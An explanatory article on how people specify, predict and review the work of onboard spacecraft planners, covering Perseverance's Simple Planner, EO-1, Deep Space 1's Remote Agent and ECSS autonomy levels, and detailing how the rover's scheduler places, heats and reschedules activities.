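# Human oversight of onboard spacecraft planning: specifying intent, predicting and explaining plans, and reviewing what the spacecraft did

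## How spacecraft are commanded and what an onboard planner changes

Most spacecraft run command sequences, which are lists of commands that people on Earth write, check and send up in advance. A sequence usually fixes when each command starts. An onboard planner is flight software that takes over part of that timing. Operators send it the activities they want, with priorities and conditions, and the software determines when each one runs and, in some cases, whether it runs at all.

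NASA tried onboard planners on a few spacecraft from 1999 onwards. Its Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in February 2021, has relied on one for routine operations since October 2023. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California, which runs the rover for NASA, uses the name Simple Planner for the planner on the rover together with the tools and procedures on the ground. Connell, Reich and colleagues (2025) explain in *Simple Planner on Mars2020* that the system lets the rover adjust when temperatures or the battery differ from the forecast, or when an activity fails or ends early or late. The people who run the rover therefore no longer schedule every activity to the minute, but they are still responsible for the result.

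### One planning cycle on a Mars rover

The older way of working is easiest to follow on the Curiosity rover, which landed in 2012. *A Case Study of Productivity Challenges in Mars Science Laboratory Operations* (Gaines, Doran and colleagues, 2017) covers three of its science campaigns from when the team ran the rover with timed sequences. The team plans in sols, Martian days of about 24 hours and 40 minutes.

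Planners begin each shift with the latest data the rover sent to Earth. The team calls a transmission "decisional" if its data arrive before the next shift starts, because only those data can shape the next plan. The rover therefore has to finish a drive and take the pictures that follow it before the decisional transmission, or the planners will not know where it stopped.

*Operating Deep Space Autonomous Spacecraft* (Castano, Rossi and colleagues, 2023) describes three forms of engineering data that spacecraft send down. Time series track measured values such as battery charge. Event records are time-stamped messages that the flight software issues when something happens. Data products are files of engineering or science data, including images. The downlink team must use these data to establish that the commands ran correctly, that the spacecraft is healthy, and that it stayed within its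 flight rules, the standing limits on its operation.

Then people choose what to do next. Scientists propose observations, and engineers run simulations and tell them how many the rover can make. Chan, Argueta and colleagues interviewed ten Mars rover operators for *Human-Computer Interaction Glow Up* (2021) and found that the team forms its intent over many rounds between scientists and engineers. Once the team agrees on a plan, engineers translate each activity into commands and check the result against the flight rules. Perseverance had about 800 of these rules around the time it landed. Software checked about 60 of them, and people checked the rest mostly by hand, according to *Mars 2020 Simple Planner* (Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues, 2025).

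All this takes most of a working day or more. *Prototyping an Onboard Scheduler for the Mars 2020 Rover* (Rabideau and Benowitz, 2017) reports that creating the sequences alone could take over nine hours on Curiosity. Perseverance's designers aimed for five hours, and by March 2025 the team averaged just under six for a one-sol plan.

The finished files go up in the Martian morning, directly from Earth to an antenna on the rover's deck. The team waits while the rover carries out the commands during its sol. When the new data arrive, engineers relate them to the commands that produced them, a step they call "closing the U", and the next shift begins.

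This daily round is called tactical planning. Curiosity's team also does strategic planning, which looks weeks or months ahead to the region the team wants to explore and the route there. Teams can prepare much further ahead when a spacecraft follows a predictable orbit. Castano and colleagues give the example of Cassini, whose team planned its path around Saturn ten years before the main mission and drafted the commands two years before it. Even Cassini's near-term planning cycle began about 20 weeks before execution. A rover team cannot prepare commands that far ahead, because it does not know what rocks the rover will find or exactly where a drive will end.

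### Light delay and limited contact

NASA's *Mars Relay Network* page lists the one-way travel time for a radio signal between Earth and Mars as about 3 to 22.4 minutes, depending on where the planets are in their orbits. The page also shows that contact is intermittent. A rover has no line of sight to Earth for about 12 hours a day, and nearly all its science data (99.9%, by JPL's figure) travel through orbiters that each pass overhead only a few times a day. The orbiter MAVEN fell silent in December 2025, and NASA declared its mission over in June 2026, which leaves three orbiters in regular relay use and a fourth as backup.

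Working hours add a further delay. Curiosity's team works mostly during the day on Earth, and the Martian day shifts relative to Earth's. When the rover's end-of-day data arrive late in the evening in California, planning waits until the next morning, by which time the rover is starting a new sol without new instructions. The team has to plan these "restricted" sols in advance and usually avoids driving on them, because a drive would leave too little information for planning the following sol. Restricted sols made up 41% of the mission when Gaines and colleagues counted them.

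A signal takes roughly four hours to travel between Earth and Neptune. JPL has used an imagined mission to Neptune and its moon Triton to work out how people would run a more autonomous spacecraft. In *Operations for Autonomous Spacecraft*, Castano, Vaquero and colleagues chose that setting for its long delay, scarce bandwidth, short flybys and fast-changing phenomena. If the spacecraft detected a plume rising from Triton and waited for instructions from Earth, signal travel alone would take about eight hours, and the flyby might be over before the instructions arrived.

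### The same day, written two ways

Connell and colleagues show one afternoon of Perseverance's work in both formats. The rover has to do remote science (observations from a distance, with instruments such as those on its mast), drive, and then photograph its new surroundings. In the older format, a master sequence starts each block of work at a time set to the second. The newer format is a plan file, which gives the onboard planner conditions to satisfy.

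| | Master sequence | Plan file |
|---|---|---|
| Wake-up and heating | Computer wakes at 11:42:03, heating at 11:50:42 | The planner works out the times on board |
| Remote science | Starts 11:54:30, cleanup at 13:05:38 | Between 11:30 and 13:30; expected to take 53 minutes; needs mast and camera heating |
| Drive | Starts 13:12:34, cleanup at 15:10:21 | After remote science; needs mobility heating; not during a relay pass |
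| Post-drive imaging | Starts 15:19:50, cleanup at 15:53:54 | After the drive; not in parallel with remote science |
| Shutdown | 15:59:12 | The planner works out the time on board |

A cleanup is a sequence that ends anything still running, so that one block does not run into the next. In the master sequence, remote science has 71 minutes before its cleanup, although the team expects it to need only 53. If the team is right, remote science finishes at about 12:47 and the rover stays awake for 25 minutes waiting for the drive. Under the plan file, the planner can start the drive earlier if the motors are warm and no relay pass is in the way, or later if remote science runs long. Cleanups become rare because they run only when an activity has reached its cutoff and the software has to stop it.

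Operators pad the time allotted to each activity because an overrun does more damage than a gap. An activity that runs long can cancel the next one and whatever depends on it, and the team must then find out where the plan failed before it can write another. *Onboard Planning for the Mars 2020 Perseverance Rover* (Gaines, Chien and colleagues, 2022) reports that padding keeps such cancellations to fewer than one plan in a hundred. It also reports that blocks of activity on Curiosity finished more than 20% early on average, and the rover then waited for the next fixed start time. Waiting uses energy as well as time, because Perseverance drains its battery just by being awake (Chien, 2025, *Trusted AI on Mars*).

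For one Curiosity campaign of 19 sols, Gaines and colleagues estimated that the rover had enough spare energy and idle waking time for another 72 hours of campaign work. Padded durations account for only part of that. The largest losses came from restricted sols and other occasions when the team needed to see new data before it could go on. In plans covering several sols, people also ran short of time to prepare activities. A planner that only rearranges the activities it is given could do little about these losses, because it would have too few activities to schedule.

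### Planner, scheduler and executive

Artificial intelligence researchers distinguish planning from scheduling, though the word "planner" is often used for both. *Bridging the gap between planning and scheduling* (Smith, Frank and Jónsson, 2000) describes planning as mainly a matter of choosing which actions will achieve a goal, where one choice often forces others. In scheduling, most of the actions are already settled, and the difficulty is ordering a large number of them within limits of time and resources. An executive then carries out the result by starting each action, monitoring what happens and responding to the outcome. *Survey of Command Execution Systems for NASA Spacecraft and Robots* (Verma, Jónsson and colleagues, 2005) stresses that even a good plan needs an executive before it is useful on a real machine.

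By these definitions, Perseverance's onboard planner is a scheduler, as Rabideau and Benowitz acknowledged when they were prototyping it. People supply the activities. The software finds a start time for each or leaves it out, and adds the wake-ups, shutdowns and heating that the activities require, but it does not add observations. The software in the Neptune study can. If it detects a plume while mapping Triton, it adds observations of the plume with two cameras and a spectrometer, then reworks the mapping to lose as little coverage as it can. Mission teams call both kinds of software "planners".

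### One expected outcome, or many acceptable ones

Engineers can easily check how a timed sequence went because it lists what should happen and when. With good models of the spacecraft, they can predict its state closely, and if the measurements match the prediction, they can be fairly confident that all went well. Some sequences also contain control logic and responses to events, within narrow limits, according to Troesch, Mirza and colleagues (2020), who developed a different onboard planning system at JPL. But in general a sequence either runs as written or stops early because of a fault.

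A planner makes that test much weaker. Castano and colleagues observe that a small difference in the state of the spacecraft or its surroundings can lead to a drastically different course of events that is still "nominal", or working as intended, because it correctly carries out what the operators asked for. On one sol, remote science might end ten minutes early and leave enough energy for an observation that the team had marked as optional. On a colder sol, the same plan might need longer heating and the observation would drop out, but neither result would indicate a fault.

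Perseverance has many chances to diverge in this way. The planner revises its schedule hourly while the rover is awake, and again when an activity fails or ends much earlier or later than expected. Chien counts 10,688 scheduling cycles in the 384 plans the planner had executed by 25 September 2025, or about 28 per plan.

The range of outcomes still depends on how much latitude people give the planner, and Perseverance's team gives it rather little. Hazelrig and colleagues rule out plans that could branch into different kinds of day, so a sol planned for driving can't become one spent drilling. Time windows, required orderings and limits on what may run in parallel are generally enough for people to predict how the day will go, even if two activities swap places. If an orbiter were free to interrupt its mapping of Neptune to observe a passing storm, its operators would have far more to predict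 beforehand and more to work out afterwards.

### What "human in the loop" means here

Someone supervising a self-driving car can see the road and brake at once. Controllers of a satellite in low Earth orbit are out of contact much of the time, but while it is above a ground station, their commands reach it in a few thousandths of a second and they can watch the response. A Mars rover's operators cannot watch it act or intervene in real time. Before uplink, they decide which activities to request, under what conditions and in what order of priority, and whether the plan is fit to send. After downlink, they review what the rover did and decide how to respond. Between uplink and downlink, only software can act, including the fault protection that halts activities when something goes wrong.

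All of that was also true of the master sequence, under which nobody on Earth could have stopped a timed drive halfway. With the planner, the operators also no longer set every start time before uplink, but they can still fix one where they want to by shrinking the activity's time window until it allows only a single start time, which the team calls a "pin". They still use a master sequence for some work, such as recovering the rover from safe mode (the protective state it enters after a serious fault) or updating its flight software.

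Mars teams also use the phrase "ground in the loop", but more narrowly, for a point where work has to wait until people have looked at new data, for example to pick a rock to study after a drive. Operators keep such points where they want to make the choice themselves. Each one delays that piece of work until at least the next uplink.

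## Deciding how much planning to hand to the spacecraft

Teams usually decide how much planning to hand to a spacecraft one task at a time. A team can let software choose which rock to photograph but still decide when each drive starts, or let software rearrange a week of observations but never fire the engine. For each task, the team weighs the benefit of a faster or better-informed decision on board against the work of testing the software and the potential loss from a bad decision.

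### Four levels of autonomy

The European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS) writes engineering standards for European space projects. The current edition of its standard on operating spacecraft, ECSS-E-ST-70-11C (ECSS, 2025), distinguishes four levels of autonomy for a mission's normal work.

| Level | Wording in the standard | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | "Mission execution under ground control; limited on-board capability for safety issues" | People control normal work in real time, and the spacecraft holds some deferred commands for safety |
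| E2 | "Execution of pre-planned, ground-defined, mission operations on-board" | The spacecraft stores deferred commands and runs them later |
| E3 | "Execution of adaptive mission operations on-board" | Events on board trigger responses and procedures |
| E4 | "Execution of goal-oriented mission operations on-board" | The software replans to meet goals |

GMV's *Autonomy in Space Systems* uses an older wording of the table, with "time-tagged" where the current edition has "deferred". The standard's "on-board scheduler" at E2 only holds commands until they are due. Unlike Perseverance's scheduler, it does not work out when they should run.

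A rover's master sequence belongs at E2, and partly at E3 where it contains responses to events. At E3, an event triggers a response that people wrote beforehand, while at E4 the software builds the response itself. Perseverance's planner and the software in JPL's Neptune study both replan on board, which suggests E4, but only the Neptune software can add observations, so operators cannot tell from the level alone how much latitude they are giving.

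A spacecraft does not need a high level of autonomy to operate for long periods without people. Under the standard, a deep-space mission should typically be able to continue normal operations without ground contact for ten days plus the longest solar conjunction, when the Sun interferes with radio contact. Stored commands can cover that period if little changes. At every level of autonomy, ground operators must be able to switch each autonomous function on and off individually. In normal modes, a function they switch off must stay off until they switch it on again.

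### Reasons to delegate and reasons not to

The usual argument for planning on board is that it avoids delay, which can be long even for a spacecraft close to Earth. NASA launched Earth Observing-1 (EO-1) into low Earth orbit in 2000, and from 2003 the satellite carried the Autonomous Sciencecraft, software that analysed its images and revised its plans. *Lessons learned from the Autonomous Sciencecraft on Earth Observing One* (Chien, Sherwood and colleagues, 2006) gives the timeline for 7 May 2004. At 13:40 GMT the satellite photographed Mount Erebus, a volcano in Antarctica. By 14:47 the software had detected increased heat, and by 15:03 the planner had scheduled another image of Erebus, dropping one of the volcano Stromboli to make room. The satellite photographed Erebus again at 20:10. The same response would have taken 12 to 26 days through the normal process on the ground.

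Signal travel accounted for almost none of those days. According to *Mission Operations with Autonomy*, by Rabideau, Chien and colleagues, staff delivered image data from the ground stations on tape, often after several days, and scientists changed their priorities at a weekly meeting. Managers could have sped up much of this without putting a planner on board. For urgent targets, teams sometimes rushed the data down and reworked the plan by hand, with considerable effort.

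Reorganising work on Earth cannot shorten the light delay to Jupiter. JPL first built its MEXEC planner as a prototype for Europa Clipper, a mission to Jupiter's moon Europa, because radiation there can restart a spacecraft's computer during a flyby. A fixed recovery procedure could make the spacecraft safe, but the timing of the restart would determine which observations could still fit in the flyby.

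Onboard planning can also make better use of time and energy, even when nothing urgent happens. During development, Perseverance's team estimated that the rover's planner would shorten its main mission by about 70 sols (Moffi, Chien and colleagues, 2024, *Simple Planner on Mars2020 General Overview*). Automation can save staff time too. On EO-1 it cut operating costs by over $1 million a year, which helped the mission win an extension from 2005 to 2007. Part of that saving came from automated planning on the ground rather than from the onboard planner.

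Despite these gains, onboard planning requires more testing. Remote Agent, the software that NASA tried on its Deep Space 1 probe in 1999, had to cope with far more situations than a fixed sequence. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) reports that the team could run only ten tests in four weeks on one of the most realistic testbeds. As the flight approached, the team's review board rejected 8 of the last 20 proposed code changes because each would have needed a new round of tests. The board often preferred to fly software with a known bug and restrict the scenario so that the bug would not occur. Perseverance's team similarly dropped a whole feature, an onboard check of data volume, because its benefit would have been too small.

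A planner can also surprise people when its information about the spacecraft is slightly wrong. On EO-1, the software had to send a command a little early to have a subsystem on at 10:00. If the subsystem came on before 10:00, the planner added the measured power use to the use it had predicted from 10:00 onwards, counting the same power twice. In the worst case, it deleted later activities to correct a power shortage that did not exist. Operators could also disrupt the schedule, because commands they sent directly appeared to the software as unexplained changes in the spacecraft. Engineers flew a simpler planning scheme than the software could support, partly to make its behaviour easier to predict. The ECSS standard now requires a spacecraft to have a way to avoid or recover from conflicts between ground commands and its own actions.

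How much planning a team will hand to the spacecraft depends on what it could lose. Chien and colleagues acknowledge that they could accept more risk on EO-1 because the satellite had already finished its main mission. Most losses from a planner's choices are much less serious than losing a spacecraft, but they still affect someone. The planner dropped the Stromboli image in line with priorities that scientists had set, and whoever wanted it had no chance to object that day.

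### What earlier missions delegated

Reich and Chien (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Trusted Autonomy on Mars*, list four onboard planners that flew before Perseverance's. Three were technology demonstrations, and only EO-1's was adopted for routine mission operations. The list also includes two Mars rover functions, AEGIS and self-driving, in which software makes narrower decisions.

| Mission or function | What operators sent | What the spacecraft decided | What people reviewed |
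|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Space 1, Remote Agent (1999) | Goals for a set period | A plan to meet them, and a new plan after a failure | Telemetry, which the team monitored around the clock |
| EO-1, Autonomous Sciencecraft (2003–2017) | Observation goals with priorities | Detailed commands, and which images to add or drop | Summaries of detections, then the images |
| IPEX (2013–2015) | Imaging requests, with a baseline schedule from the ground | Changes to suit power, time and storage, and some extra images | Engineering data, processing statistics and a sample of images |
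| ASTERIA, MEXEC (2019) | Ordinary sequences rewritten as task networks | Very little, because the tasks had a fixed order | Whether tasks ran in order and on time |
| Mars rovers, AEGIS (from 2010) | Criteria for a good target | Which target to observe | The observations |
| Mars rovers, self-driving | A destination | The path around obstacles | The rover's position and its images after the drive |

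### The Remote Agent fault

Deep Space 1's operators handed control to Remote Agent on Monday 17 May 1999. The software had a planner, an executive to carry out the plan, and a module that diagnosed failures. The team had meant to start with a 12-hour test without onboard planning, but an unrelated fault on the spacecraft used up the time for it, so they went straight to the two-day test.

Within hours, telemetry showed the planner searching along a different path from the one the team had seen in rehearsal. The spacecraft and the ground computers had different lists of asteroids to photograph, so the planner was correctly solving a slightly different problem. Nayak and colleagues count this as evidence that the planner could cope with late changes to its goals. But nobody had caught the mismatch before handing over control, and with a planner on board, an unnoticed difference in one input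 file can change the whole plan.

The engineers then staged a failure by making the camera appear stuck on. Remote Agent tried several times to turn it off, then produced a new plan that allowed for the extra power use. Remote Agent photographed its asteroids and started the ion engine. At around 7:00 on Tuesday morning, California time, the team realised that the software had not ordered the engine to stop when it should have.

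The spacecraft was healthy, so the operators did not switch Remote Agent off at once. Rayman (1999), in *Dr. Marc Rayman's Mission Log*, explains that they sent commands to learn more about the software's state before doing anything that might change it. A signal took over 13.5 minutes to make the round trip, and the operators had time to send queries and wait for the replies, some of which gave clues to the cause. They stopped the experiment late that afternoon. Remote Agent had issued a back-up shutdown command when it started the engine, and that command turned the engine off.

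The fault was in the executive. Two of its processes were each waiting for the other to act, which could happen only if certain steps happened in an unlucky order. According to JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives*, the team had run the program about 3,000 times on Earth without seeing the fault.

Engineers quickly wrote a fix. Overnight, they also designed and tested a six-hour scenario in about ten hours to cover the remaining 30% of the experiment's objectives. The project's managers approved the scenario, though it was only two days old, but refused the fix because it had not had enough testing. They understood the bug and judged that it was very unlikely to recur in six hours, and the team prepared a procedure in case it did.

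In the second run, on Friday 21 May, supporting software failed to confirm that the ion engine had changed state, so Remote Agent correctly stopped the start-up sequence. Its record of the spacecraft's state no longer matched the actual state, but the mismatch proved harmless. The team declared all its objectives met. These were to demonstrate abilities such as replanning after a failure, so the team could meet them despite two unexpected faults in about 35 hours of control. That is too little flight time to learn much about reliability.

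The project took the risk partly because a single command, from the ground or from the spacecraft's own fault protection, could disable Remote Agent completely.

### From experiment to routine use

EO-1 provides the longest record. Before EO-1 used the Autonomous Sciencecraft, its team met to choose the week's images, and a mission planner then scheduled the turns towards each target and the commands for the wheels that steady the satellite. Staff prepared the detailed commands a day ahead and seldom thought a change worth the risk after sending them up.

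Under Rabideau and colleagues' new arrangement, people would still process the orbit predictions and ground-station bookings and rank the targets. Planning software on the ground would select a workable set of targets from that ranking. Operators would then send goals to the spacecraft, where the onboard planner, CASPER, would expand them into a detailed schedule and revise it. A separate executive program would recheck the constraints immediately before each command.

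CASPER and its companion software became EO-1's main operating system in November 2004 and ran until the mission ended in 2017. JPL's *Autonomous Sciencecraft and Sensorweb* reports a total of over 67,000 images and about three million commands. The planning system controlled everything except manoeuvres and orbit burns. This is strong evidence that an onboard planner can work for years, but EO-1's job was repetitive, with only one or two images possible per orbit. Reich and Chien point out that a rover's activities are less predictable than an orbiter's and that conditions on Mars vary more than those in orbit, so success on EO-1 did not settle whether an onboard planner would work on a rover.

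JPL has since tested a faster kind of retargeting in orbit, called dynamic targeting. The satellite looks ahead along its path and decides where to point its instrument before it arrives, so it can avoid wasting images on cloud.

IPEX, a cube-shaped satellite about 10 centimetres across, launched in December 2013 and used CASPER to manage its power, storage and image processing. *Onboard Autonomy on the Intelligent Payload EXperiment (IPEX) Cubesat Mission* (Chien, Doubleday and colleagues, 2014) reports over 450 images in the first few months, and 93 scenes taken in response to the satellite's own analysis. When the battery ran low, CASPER suspended some of the processing. It could also delete old data that had little chance of reaching Earth, to make room for new data. Operators can reverse a bad schedule at the next contact but cannot recover a deleted image, and the team made deletion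 a configurable setting.

MEXEC's first flight was far more cautious. From 4 to 20 September 2019, JPL tested the planner on ASTERIA, a small space telescope that had completed its main mission. Troesch and colleagues converted the telescope's ordinary sequences into task networks and required each task to run after the one before it. If the planner could not schedule a task, or anything else unexpected happened, the software would clear the remaining tasks and stop. The tasks ran in order, though a few were a second late. The flight proved that MEXEC could work with the telescope's software, but the team said it hardly exercised the planning.

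A second experiment would have let MEXEC make real decisions. External forces gradually built up momentum in ASTERIA, and too much would put the telescope into safe mode and make it miss the observations that followed. MEXEC was to monitor the momentum, skip observations while the telescope shed the excess, and then resume. ASTERIA stopped communicating before the team could try this in space. On a ground testbed, the momentum passed the limit four times, and MEXEC recovered each time.

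### What the Mars rovers took on, and what they did not

In 2007, engineers proposed two pieces of autonomy software, AEGIS and CASPER, for the Mars Exploration Rovers, Spirit and Opportunity. AEGIS picks out rocks in the rover's images and points an instrument at those that best match the scientists' criteria. Hazelrig and colleagues report that AEGIS won approval and went into operation in 2010, while CASPER did not. Curiosity's designers also evaluated an onboard scheduler early in that mission but left it out of the design. AEGIS was added to Curiosity in 2016 and later to Perseverance.

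Hazelrig and colleagues list both refusals in their short history of rover planning but give no reasons. By the time of the 2007 decision, CASPER had been running EO-1 for more than two years, and both rovers had been on Mars since 2004, although NASA had planned for each to last 90 sols. Doubt about an untried planner therefore does not explain the decision very well, and neither does the caution a team has most reason to show at the start of a main mission.

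A more likely explanation, though this is an inference, is how far a mistake could spread. If AEGIS picks an uninteresting rock, the scientists lose one observation. Self-driving is riskier, but the risk is still limited because operators choose the destination, the rover only finds a way around obstacles, and people see where it ended up before they plan the next drive. A scheduler decides when everything happens, so one bad decision can ruin a whole day's work. On Perseverance, it also controls heating and sleep, which affect the battery. The team needed to get more done each sol than Curiosity had, which gave it a stronger reason to accept that risk and do the necessary testing.

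### One team, several craft

EO-1 also took requests from other machines. JPL linked it with scores of satellites and sensors in the air, at sea and on the ground, so that when one detected signs of an eruption or a flood, it could trigger a request for an image from another. For volcanoes alone, this "sensorweb" generated over 100,000 alerts and thousands of images without anyone approving each one. More than 35% of the images it triggered showed active heat, over 100 times the rate from an instrument that monitored continuously. This shows that the alerts were useful, but not that they led to better targets than a volcanologist would have chosen.

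People control such a network mainly by setting the rules that turn alerts into requests and the priority of each request. A badly set rule can direct many satellites to the wrong target before anyone notices.

NASA's CADRE project would leave still more to the rovers. *Exploring the Moon will require rovers that can think for themselves* (Kanjumba, 2026) describes a plan to send three small rovers to the Moon with one instruction, to work out among themselves how to explore a patch of ground. They will use MEXEC, and will work together to map the area and take radar measurements of the subsurface. In early 2025 JPL expected the rovers to fly that year, but they had not flown by early September 2026. NASA has already tried shared decisions in Earth orbit with Starling, four small satellites that it launched in 2023.

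With one rover, operators can go through the list of activities they requested and check what happened to each. If a group of rovers divides up its own work, operators have no such list for each rover before the mission starts, so they would have to judge whether any division the group might reasonably choose is acceptable. Afterwards, they would need to know which messages each rover had received from the others. If a message was lost, two rovers could survey the same ground even though each acted correctly on the information it had. Switching off one rover's planner would also be less simple, because the others could replan around it.

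## Understanding how the onboard planner builds and revises a schedule

Before operators send Perseverance a plan file, they need to predict at least roughly what the rover will do with it. The planner's method is simple enough for them to work through small cases by hand. It takes activities one at a time, in an order that people on the ground set, and gives each one a start time if it can find one that satisfies every constraint. It does not go back to improve earlier choices. When events differ enough from the schedule, the planner builds a new one. Between these revisions, a second program, the plan controller, starts the activities and slightly adjusts their timing.

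### Placing activities one at a time

*The Mars 2020 On-Board Planner* (Gaines, 2022) sets out the steps in a flowchart. The planner first reads the rover's current state, such as its battery charge, and adds to the schedule whatever it cannot move: communication windows, which other software controls, and activities that are already running or about to start. It then considers the remaining activities in priority order. In Rabideau and Benowitz's design, every mandatory activity comes before every optional one, so that an optional activity cannot use time or energy that a mandatory one needs.

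A priority is therefore a place in a queue and need not match an activity's scientific value. If a set of images must follow a drive, it has to come later in the queue, because the planner cannot place the images after a drive it has not yet scheduled. The team debated whether the rover should work out such dependencies itself, but kept the task on the ground because the rover's order could have conflicted with what operators intended.

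For each activity, the planner starts with the time window that operators set for it and removes every start time that would break a constraint. It tests start times by temporarily adding the activity to timelines, which are projections of a resource or state over the rest of the plan, and checking for a violation on any of them.

| Check | Condition for keeping a start time |
|---|---|
| Time | The activity fits its window and does not conflict with a communication window |
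| Dependencies | Earlier activities have the status that the plan requires, or should have it by then |
| Shared resources | No overlapping activity needs the same equipment, and a sequence engine (a program that runs command sequences) is free |
| Peak power | Everything running at once, including heaters, stays under the power limit |
| Heating | The parts that the activity uses can be warm enough in time |
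| Energy | The battery stays above its minimum charge |

Optional activities must also leave enough charge for the next plan. Rabideau and Benowitz exempt mandatory activities from this second limit, so if one uses more energy than expected, the team may be able to do less on the following sol.

When several start times were valid, the 2017 prototype took the earliest. A later version takes the one closest to a preferred time in the plan file. If no start time is valid, the planner leaves the activity out and goes on to the next. Operators can let some activities, such as drives, run longer than their minimum duration when resources allow. The prototype found the duration by binary search, repeatedly halving the range of possible values.

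Gaines and colleagues explain in their paper on Perseverance's planner that once the planner has placed an activity, it does not move or delete it while building that schedule. When it builds the next schedule, it can reconsider every activity that the rover has not yet committed to running. An activity that did not fit in the schedule built at 10:00 may therefore fit in the one built at 11:00.

An activity can also be missing from a schedule because the planner has not considered it yet. A plan file can hold up to 100 activities, but the planner considers only a limited number at a time and keeps the rest in a waiting list called the hopper. *In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines, 2024) describes a test with 20 activities and a limit of ten. The first schedule contained ten, and the next added five more as earlier ones made room. The limit must be large enough to include all mandatory activities,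 so they should not have to wait.

### Heating

Perseverance's motors and some of its instruments must be warm before the rover can use them. Operators state which parts an activity needs, and the planner adds a preheat before the activity and maintenance heating during it. *The Mars 2020 OnBoard Planner* (Gaines, 2025) calls this "by far the most complicated part" of the software.

Preheats are difficult to schedule because their length depends on when they start. Early in the Martian day the rover is colder, so the same drive needs longer heating and more energy than in the afternoon. Depending on the time of day, a part may need no heating, or the heaters may be unable to warm it enough. The planner looks up the heating time in a table and treats temperatures as constant within ten-minute intervals, so it does not have to test every possible minute.

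Activities scheduled close together can share a preheat if they use the same heated part of the rover. This links otherwise unrelated activities. If the first of a pair drops out of the schedule, the second requires the energy for the entire preheat and may no longer fit the energy budget.

The table only provides a forecast. During the sol, the rover measures its temperatures, starts heating later if they are higher than predicted, and heats for longer if they are lower. Chien reports that this adjustment improved the data from SHERLOC, a spectrometer on the rover's arm. Under timed sequences, operators allowed for the coldest likely conditions, so SHERLOC often ran warmer than was ideal.

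A long preheat can make an activity miss a narrow window. The ground software therefore adds a helper activity that starts 20 minutes earlier when a heated activity has less than 15 minutes of flexibility. The rover then wakes sooner and uses more energy keeping the part warm, but the activity is less likely to miss its window.

### Waking and sleeping

Perseverance's battery charges only while the rover is asleep, because the computer uses more power when awake than the radioisotope generator supplies. The planner assumes that the rover is asleep unless an activity needs it awake. When it places such an activity, it uses an existing waking period if one covers the time, extends one nearby, or adds a new one with its own wake-up and shutdown.

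The rover has to stay asleep for a minimum time after each shutdown, which protects it from switching on and off too often. The planner therefore keeps it awake between activities that are only a few minutes apart. In the last step of Gaines's flowchart, the planner also adds waking time to use energy when the battery would otherwise exceed its maximum charge. An operator who sees the rover awake with nothing to do should check both possibilities before suspecting a fault.

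The energy check uses a shortcut that can keep an activity out of the schedule. *Scheduling with Complex Consumptive Resources for a Planetary Rover* (2020) compares three ways to find start times that leave enough charge. The team chose one called Probe. In each stretch of time that has passed the other checks, Probe tests only the time closest to the activity's preferred start. Any time it accepts satisfies the energy limits, as far as the planner's model is right, but it can miss other times that would have worked. For example, the planner could drop an observation with a preferred start of 13:00 because the battery is too low then, even if another 40 minutes of sleep would have charged the battery enough.

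When the battery is low, the planner may also have to schedule short periods of work separated by naps. *Using a Model of Scheduler Runtime to Improve the Effectiveness of Scheduling* (Bhaskaran, Agrawal and colleagues, 2020) calls this pattern "sawtoothing". These schedules take longer to compute because the planner must recalculate the battery's charge through every nap.

### Why the method is so simple

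Perseverance's main processor runs at 133 megahertz. Reich and Chien put its speed at about 133 million instructions per second, one fiftieth of a modern phone's. Parjan and Gaines give 266 million, which is still very slow. About 90 software tasks share the processor, including some that keep the rover safe.

Each activity the planner places makes the next one take longer to check, because the planner must project more changes in charge and power. In the worst case, computing time grows with the cube of the number of activities, so doubling the activities could make planning take eight times as long. The designers did not let the planner undo earlier choices and try others, because it might then repeat much of this work many times. They wanted to keep the estimated time for one schedule under 30 seconds, with 60 seconds as a hard limit for their estimates.

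The planner took six seconds on average in its first year of operations, by Gaines's count. A more thorough method would have had to fit within the time limit in the slowest cases, not just on average, and its added complexity would have required more testing. Moffi and colleagues state in their overview of the system that "this is not an optimal planner". They aimed to reduce the largest sources of waste and accepted that some time and energy would go unused.

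### When the planner starts again

Reich and Chien list the events that make the planner build a new schedule:

- A new plan file takes effect, or the rover wakes up.
- An activity fails, or the software aborts it.
- An activity ends earlier or later than scheduled by more than a set amount.
- The plan controller vetoes an activity because it has waited too long to start.
- A timer runs out, which happens hourly while the rover is awake.

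The planner has run between 5 and 55 times per sol, with an average of about 16. A throttle limits how often it runs so that other software gets enough processor time.

In an early design, the planner was to run every six minutes whether or not anything had changed. *Analyzing the effectiveness of rescheduling and Flexible Execution methods to address uncertainty* (Agrawal, Chi and colleagues, 2021) explains that it might have been computing for 3.5 of every six minutes. Software that busy could have only a very low priority on the processor, and constant interruptions would have slowed it further. Running the planner mainly in response to events let the team give it a higher priority than the software that steers the rover around obstacles, so generating a new schedule can briefly delay a drive. Because events trigger most runs, operators cannot list in advance all the times when the planner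 will reconsider the schedule, which a fixed interval would have allowed.

The rover keeps working while the planner computes a new schedule, so the software uses a commit window, a short period that starts when the planner does and is meant to last at least as long as the computation. Activities due to start in the window go ahead under the old schedule if they are still eligible. The planner treats these activities as fixed, and the new schedule cannot start anything else until the window ends.

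Suppose the planner starts at 12:27:00 and the commit window lasts 60 seconds, the time the designers allotted, according to Bhaskaran and colleagues. An observation due at 12:27:40 stays in the schedule at that time, even if the event that triggered the new schedule has made something else more urgent. The earliest start time the new schedule can assign is 12:28:00. Bhaskaran and colleagues calculated that, with 15 new schedules per sol, such waits could add up to 15 minutes, or about 8% of the rover's productive time.

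They proposed to predict each computing time and shorten the window to match. Their predictions were much more accurate than a fixed figure, but the team decided that the gain did not justify the extra software and testing, so Perseverance uses a fixed-length window.

### Moving activities without a new schedule

The plan controller recovers some of the time lost to waiting. *Embedding a Scheduler in Execution for a Planetary Rover* (Chi, Chien and colleagues, 2018) introduced the idea for this rover under the name "flexible execution". About once per second, the controller compares the schedule with what is happening. If the rover is idle and the next activity is ready, the controller can "pull" the activity to an earlier start. If an activity is not ready at its scheduled time, perhaps because a motor is still cold, the controller can "push" it later. If the delay grows too long, the controller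 vetoes the activity and the planner builds a new schedule, which may place the activity later in its window or leave it out.

The controller can respond so quickly because it checks less than the planner does. In the version that Bhaskaran and colleagues describe, the controller respects time windows and required states and keeps activities in their scheduled order. It does not fully model energy, on the assumption that moving an activity by a few minutes will not change the battery's charge much. If an operator sees that two activities have swapped places or that one has disappeared, the likely cause is therefore a new schedule from the planner, not an adjustment by the controller.

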